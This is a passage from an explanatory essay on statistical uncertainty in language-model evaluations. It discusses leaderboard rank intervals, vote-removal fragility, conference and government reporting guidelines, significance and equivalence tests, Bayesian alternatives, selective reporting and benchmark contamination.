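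Both methods in their basic form treat votes as independent. By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, so many votes came from the same people, and the true uncertainty may be larger than these methods estimate.

Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of ranks beside each score. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above its lower end.

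| Model | Interval | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1490–1510 | 1–2 |
| B | 1482–1502 | 1–3 |
| C | 1465–1485 | 2–3 |

Arena's announcement calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap. By that rule A and C are tied, even though A's whole score interval is above C's, so it is better to compare the score intervals.

Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference at the 0.05 level. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, it requires a p-value below about 0.006. This is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for about nine comparisons, but a leaderboard with dozens of models involves far more.

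Close rankings are normal on such sites. *SWE-Duel* (2026) pits coding agents against each other, and no two adjacent entries among its 11 were distinguishable at the 95% level. The leader, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, had a rank interval of 1 to 5, and six entries had intervals that included first place. The software around a model could matter more than the model itself. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 had an interval of 1 to 6 in one agent program and 7 to 9 in another.

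### Removing two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm the change. In an old Chatbot Arena data set, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

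In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the Bradley–Terry model gives them a very low probability, so fitting them lowers the loser's score.

Removing votes at random had much less effect. Dropping a random 1% of the votes, about 575, left the same leader in 77 of 100 trials. A ranking based on intervals was also more robust, and it took 29 votes to change which models shared first place.

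Huang and colleagues regard their check as a complement to confidence intervals, because it shows whether a conclusion depends on a handful of observations. But the fraction of votes removed is a poor measure of how fragile a ranking is, because the fraction needed to erase a barely significant lead shrinks as the data set grows. If one model beats another 5,098 to 4,902 in 10,000 votes, its lead is just significant at the 0.05 level, and deleting 196 of its wins, about 2% of the votes, erases it. With a million votes, deleting about 0.2% erases a lead at the same significance level.

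The comparisons with other data sets fit this reading. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top NBA team, and careless voting can't explain that because game results don't depend on votes. The most robust ranking was MT-bench's, where 92 of 3,355 expert votes had to be removed to change the top model. Huang and colleagues credit its expert judges and carefully written questions, but it also had only six models, which makes a large gap between the top two more likely.

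Selection is a more serious problem for such leaderboards, and the intervals don't account for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some large developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. This is another case of multiple comparisons. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, and the published interval is centred on that inflated score.

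## Should model evaluations report significance tests?

Several conferences, researchers and public bodies recommend that language model evaluations report statistical uncertainty, and some mention significance tests specifically. The argument for testing has three premises.

1. A gap between two models' scores can arise by chance.
2. Readers treat published gaps as real and act on them.
3. A significance test limits how often a chance result passes for progress.

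### What the guidelines ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects any paper without its checklist. One question on the checklist is whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors can answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They can also answer no and explain why, for example because it would take too much extra computation. NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

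The checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2021 had one line about error bars. NeurIPS added a mention of statistical significance in 2023 and detailed instructions in 2024, such as to state which source of variation the bars cover. The computer scientist Ben Recht traces this history in a critical blog post (*Standard Error of What Now*, 2025).

The item does not require a comparison between models, so researchers can answer yes by showing error bars over three random seeds, without testing whether their model would beat a rival on new questions. Researchers also disagree about whether error bars should include variation across seeds. Sälevä and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Steven Bethard that researchers should tune the seed like any other setting instead of using it to estimate a distribution of scores.

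ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which covers the main NLP conferences, asks for "descriptive statistics" such as error bars. Authors must also state whether a score is an average, a maximum or a single run. The checklist mentions significance only to explain why papers should state the size of their test sets.

Public bodies are no stricter. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires rigorous evaluations from developers who sign it, and lists measuring statistical significance and power among the ways to show rigour. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices published by the US standards institute NIST in January 2026, includes a section on analysing and reporting results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) tells evaluators to consider power when they choose a benchmark,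 but does not cover how to interpret results. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

Miller recommends that evaluations report standard errors and paired differences. Bean and colleagues recommend statistical methods for comparing models, and found that few of the benchmark papers they reviewed had used them.

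### When a test adds nothing

Recht sees little use for error bars on a benchmark such as AIME, which has 15 questions. He finds it interesting if a machine can solve even one of them, and says anyone who wants to know more can look at the answers.

An evaluation doesn't need a significance test to show that a model can do something at all, but it does need one to compare models. Suppose model A solves 12 problems on a 15-problem exam and model B solves 10, with three problems that only A solves and one that only B solves. Four fair coin tosses would split 3–1 or more unevenly 62.5% of the time, so this result is little evidence that A is better. Reading the answers would show how each model went wrong, but not which is likely to do better on next year's exam.

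A test is also unnecessary when the gap is many times its standard error, as when one model gets 95% of 1,000 independent questions right and another gets 60%.

### Whether readers act on small gaps

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, gives some evidence for the second premise: technology executives recite their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders, and news of one company's results on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets. For two models that score around 88% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points for the difference, so a lead of less than about half a point could easily be due to chance, even if the questions are independent.

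Recht doubts that statistics would have helped the field. The big ideas of the past 15 years, such as larger networks and attention mechanisms, came from researchers following what felt right. Nobody has shown that the NeurIPS guidelines improve the papers.

The field's history is a fair argument against requiring a significance test in every paper. Ideas like attention spread because they worked on many tasks and in many labs, which is stronger evidence than one small p-value. But we can learn little from the successful ideas about how much time researchers lost on gains that weren't real.

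There is also some evidence that p-values help predict which results will hold up. Words that passed Bestgen's document-level tests nearly always held up in larger corpora, and the parsers with the smallest p-values in Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues' study more often outperformed their competitors on other kinds of text. Neither result shows that a checklist improves research, so neither answers Recht's complaint that such evidence is missing.

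### No two models are exactly equal

Kilgarriff's objection to testing word frequencies applies to models as well, since two different models almost certainly differ in accuracy at some decimal place.

One reply is that the test still limits how often the worse model appears significantly better. If model A is truly better by a tiny amount, B will come out significantly better in a valid two-sided test at the 0.05 level at most 2.5% of the time. A significant result is therefore useful evidence about which model is better, even to someone who never believed they were equal.

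It does not show that the difference is worth caring about. For that, a researcher can choose a minimum difference m that matters and test the null hypothesis that A's lead is m or less. With an observed gap d, the test statistic is:

z = (d − m) / SE

An equivalence test supports the claim that two models are about as good as each other. Its null hypothesis is that they differ by at least a margin m. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that A leads by at least m and one of the hypothesis that B does, and claims equivalence only if the data reject both. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. An equivalence test suits a developer who wants to show that a compressed model performs about as well as the original.

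Both tests depend on m, so a researcher who picks m after seeing the scores can usually find a value that gives the answer they want.

### The yes-or-no threshold

In *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019), Blakeley McShane, David Gal and colleagues object to thresholds of any kind. They would keep the p-value as a continuous measure and weigh it with other evidence, such as earlier results, the plausibility of the mechanism and the quality of the data. The 60–40 split on 1,000 questions illustrates their point, because whether it crossed 0.05 depended on the version of McNemar's test.

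A task force set up by the president of the American Statistical Association replied to such proposals in a 2021 statement. It said that p-values and significance tests are important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly, and that thresholds can help when someone has to make a decision.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different readers. A company choosing between two models needs a decision rule, as do leaderboard maintainers deciding whether to show a tie, and it is better to fix the rule before seeing the scores. A research paper does not have to make that decision for its readers, so it can report the exact p-value or an interval, and readers who need a threshold can apply one.

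### Choosing what to report

A significance test has a 5% false positive rate only if the researcher planned the comparison in advance. Suppose a developer tries a model with no real advantage on ten independent benchmarks and publishes only the best result. With two-sided tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant win is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Holm's correction would solve this, but readers can't apply it because they see only one of the ten results.

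In *What's in a p-value in NLP?* (2014), Anders Søgaard and colleagues found that significance depended heavily on sample size, on features of the data such as sentence length, and on which of several metrics the researcher used. They estimated that even with unbiased data and perfect metrics, NLP needs a significance threshold of about 0.0025 to keep the risk of a false positive below 5%. In the ten-benchmark example, this threshold lowers the chance of a spurious win from 22% to about 1%.

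A stricter threshold reduces power. If the laboratory that tries 100 changes, of which 10 help, uses a threshold of 0.0025, the share of false positives among its significant results falls from nearly half to about 14%, but it detects only one or two of the helpful changes instead of five. To restore its power, it would need about 2.4 times as many test items, which would also reduce the share of false positives to about 4%.

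A stricter significance threshold is a crude remedy, and Søgaard and colleagues themselves say it is not enough when the data are biased and the metrics are poor. Researchers would do better to name their main benchmark and metric in advance and report everything they tried. According to Dhar and colleagues, neither the NeurIPS nor the ACL checklist has an item about thresholds or power.

### The probability that a model is better

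Most readers want to know how likely it is that model A is better than model B. A p-value does not give this probability, though Erfan Sadeqi Azer, Daniel Khashabi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Not All Claims are Created Equal* that NLP researchers often misread it that way. A Bayesian analysis can give the probability directly, along with the probability that A is better by at least some margin.

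The probability that model A is better than model B depends on the prior. With a flat prior, which treats every possible difference as equally likely, and a normal approximation, the probability that A is worse equals the one-sided p-value. A two-sided p-value of 0.046 then becomes a 97.7% probability that A is better. This probability is easier to understand than the p-value, but it adds no evidence, and it is too high if most new models bring only small gains.

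### Five ways to describe the same gap

The table applies the alternatives to three invented comparisons, in which model A leads model B by different amounts. The smallest difference that matters is one point. The sceptical prior for the difference between models is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one point.

| | Large benchmark | Medium benchmark | Small benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
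| Gap in points | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% interval | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.04 to 3.96 | −0.9 to 6.9 |
| p-value against no difference | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.13 |
| p-value against a lead of 1 point or less | >0.999 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| p-value of the equivalence test | <0.001 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Probability that A is better, flat prior | 99.9% | 98% | 93% |
| Probability that A is better, sceptical prior | 99.9% | 92% | 75% |

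The ordinary test gives its smallest p-value on the large benchmark, where the equivalence test shows that the models perform practically the same. It also gives different results for the medium and small benchmarks, although the evidence that model A leads by more than a point is equally weak in both. The choice of prior has a large effect on the results for the small benchmark but almost none for the large one.

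Reporting only the gap, which is an effect size, would rank the three comparisons in the reverse order of their p-values and hide how uncertain the largest gap is. Sälevä and colleagues instead use "effect size" to mean a difference divided by its standard error. That ratio grows with the number of questions, so it carries much the same information as a p-value and does not measure how much better a model is.

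For most published comparisons, a confidence interval for the paired difference is the best single choice. It shows the direction, size and precision of the difference, and readers can compare it with zero or any margin they care about. A significance test is better when the difference has no natural scale, as with two distributions of text, or when many comparisons need a joint correction.

A developer can help readers even more by publishing the models' scores on every question. Anyone could then run a paired test, allow for clustering or try another margin. This fits Recht's position in a follow-up post, *Metascience of Pull Requests* (2025), where he supports only one general requirement, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but does not require it.

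### When the benchmark measures the wrong thing

The most serious objection to reporting significance tests is that sampling noise is often a smaller problem than two others that the tests can't detect. A model may have seen the questions during training, or the questions may not measure the ability that the benchmark is named after.

The total error of a comparison combines the bias with the standard error:

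total error = √(bias² + SE²)

If leaked questions inflate one model's lead by 3 points and the standard error is 1 point, the root-mean-square error is 3.16 points. Using ten times as many questions, with the same 3-point inflation, would reduce this error only to 3.02 points but make the false lead look far more statistically significant.

Hardt's work shows why benchmarks succeeded despite such problems and why they may now fail. *Quanta Magazine* reported in October 2026 that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" (*He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*). He explains in his essay that the mistake was to put test sets on the internet, when according to statistical theory they should have been locked away. Researchers then tuned their models against the same test questions for years, which should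 have made the results unreliable.

Yet models that did better on ImageNet, the main image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, also did better on many other data sets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different data set of noisy web images, and retrained the key models of the period on it. The models ranked in the same order, although absolute accuracies generally do not carry over between data sets. Hardt's essay concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not their scores.

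This evidence favours testing differences between models over putting error bars on single scores. It gives less reason to trust small gaps, because the key models of the period probably brought large improvements. Hardt and Avrim Blum designed the Ladder algorithm (2015) to guard against chance improvements. It updates a leaderboard only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin.

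Hardt thinks that even the rankings have become less reliable with language models. Developers train on different and often undisclosed data, so a worse model may win because its training prepared it better for the test. Benchmarks of similar skills also rank models in contradictory ways, according to *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). The paper proposes giving every model the same training for the benchmark before comparing them. This measures a model's potential, though, and a customer who will use the model as it comes may care more about its score without that extra training.

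The other reason is that many benchmarks now combine several tasks into one ranking, and the order of two models can depend on which other models are ranked. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average rank is now 2.0 and B's is still 1.67, so B leads. Neither model's scores have changed, and testing on more questions would not settle which ranking is right.

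The International Network's guidance asks evaluators to define what they want to measure and to justify using the benchmark to measure it. But Dhar and colleagues find that neither conference checklist has an item on whether a benchmark measures the intended ability, while both have one on statistical uncertainty. An author can therefore satisfy the statistics item by reporting precise error bars, even if the benchmark doesn't measure that ability. Bean and colleagues have better priorities than the checklists, since only one of their eight recommendations is about statistical comparison and most of the others concern what the benchmark measures.

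Sampling noise still matters, because researchers also need statistics to detect the other problems. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 public questions and 74% on 100 newly written ones. The drop could be due to chance rather than contamination, since its standard error is 4.6 points and the p-value is 0.19. Even a significant drop could mean only that the new questions are harder, so a careful researcher would check whether other models drop as much. Keeping questions secret makes contamination less likely, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

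The objection does affect how readers should interpret a significant result. Such a result is evidence against only one explanation for a gap, chance, and on a public benchmark chance may not be the most likely explanation.

### Current practice

Research on significance tests themselves seems to have become less prominent. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found none on the reliability or settings of these tests. Their collection is not exhaustive, since it omits Ulmer and colleagues' 2022 paper and Miller's 2024 paper, which both deal with such tests.

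Leaderboards built from votes, such as Arena and SWE-Duel, are ahead of most other evaluations because they publish intervals. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* observes that error bars have become more common in AI developers' announcements, including Anthropic's, but are still often missing. When they do appear, they almost always show one standard error on each side, as in Google DeepMind's report of a mathematics system's accuracy.

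The post recommends 95% intervals instead, which is good advice for a single score, because one standard error on each side covers the true value only about 68% of the time. For comparing two models by eye, bars of one standard error can work better. If both models answer the same independent questions and the standard error of their difference is about the same as that of one score, as Wang typically finds, standard-error bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.05. Touching 95% intervals correspond to about 0.0001, so a reader who requires a gap between them will dismiss many real differences. If the two scores come from separate sets of questions, touching standard-error bars correspond to a p-value of about 0.16, so the same bars can support different conclusions depending on whether the models answered the same questions.
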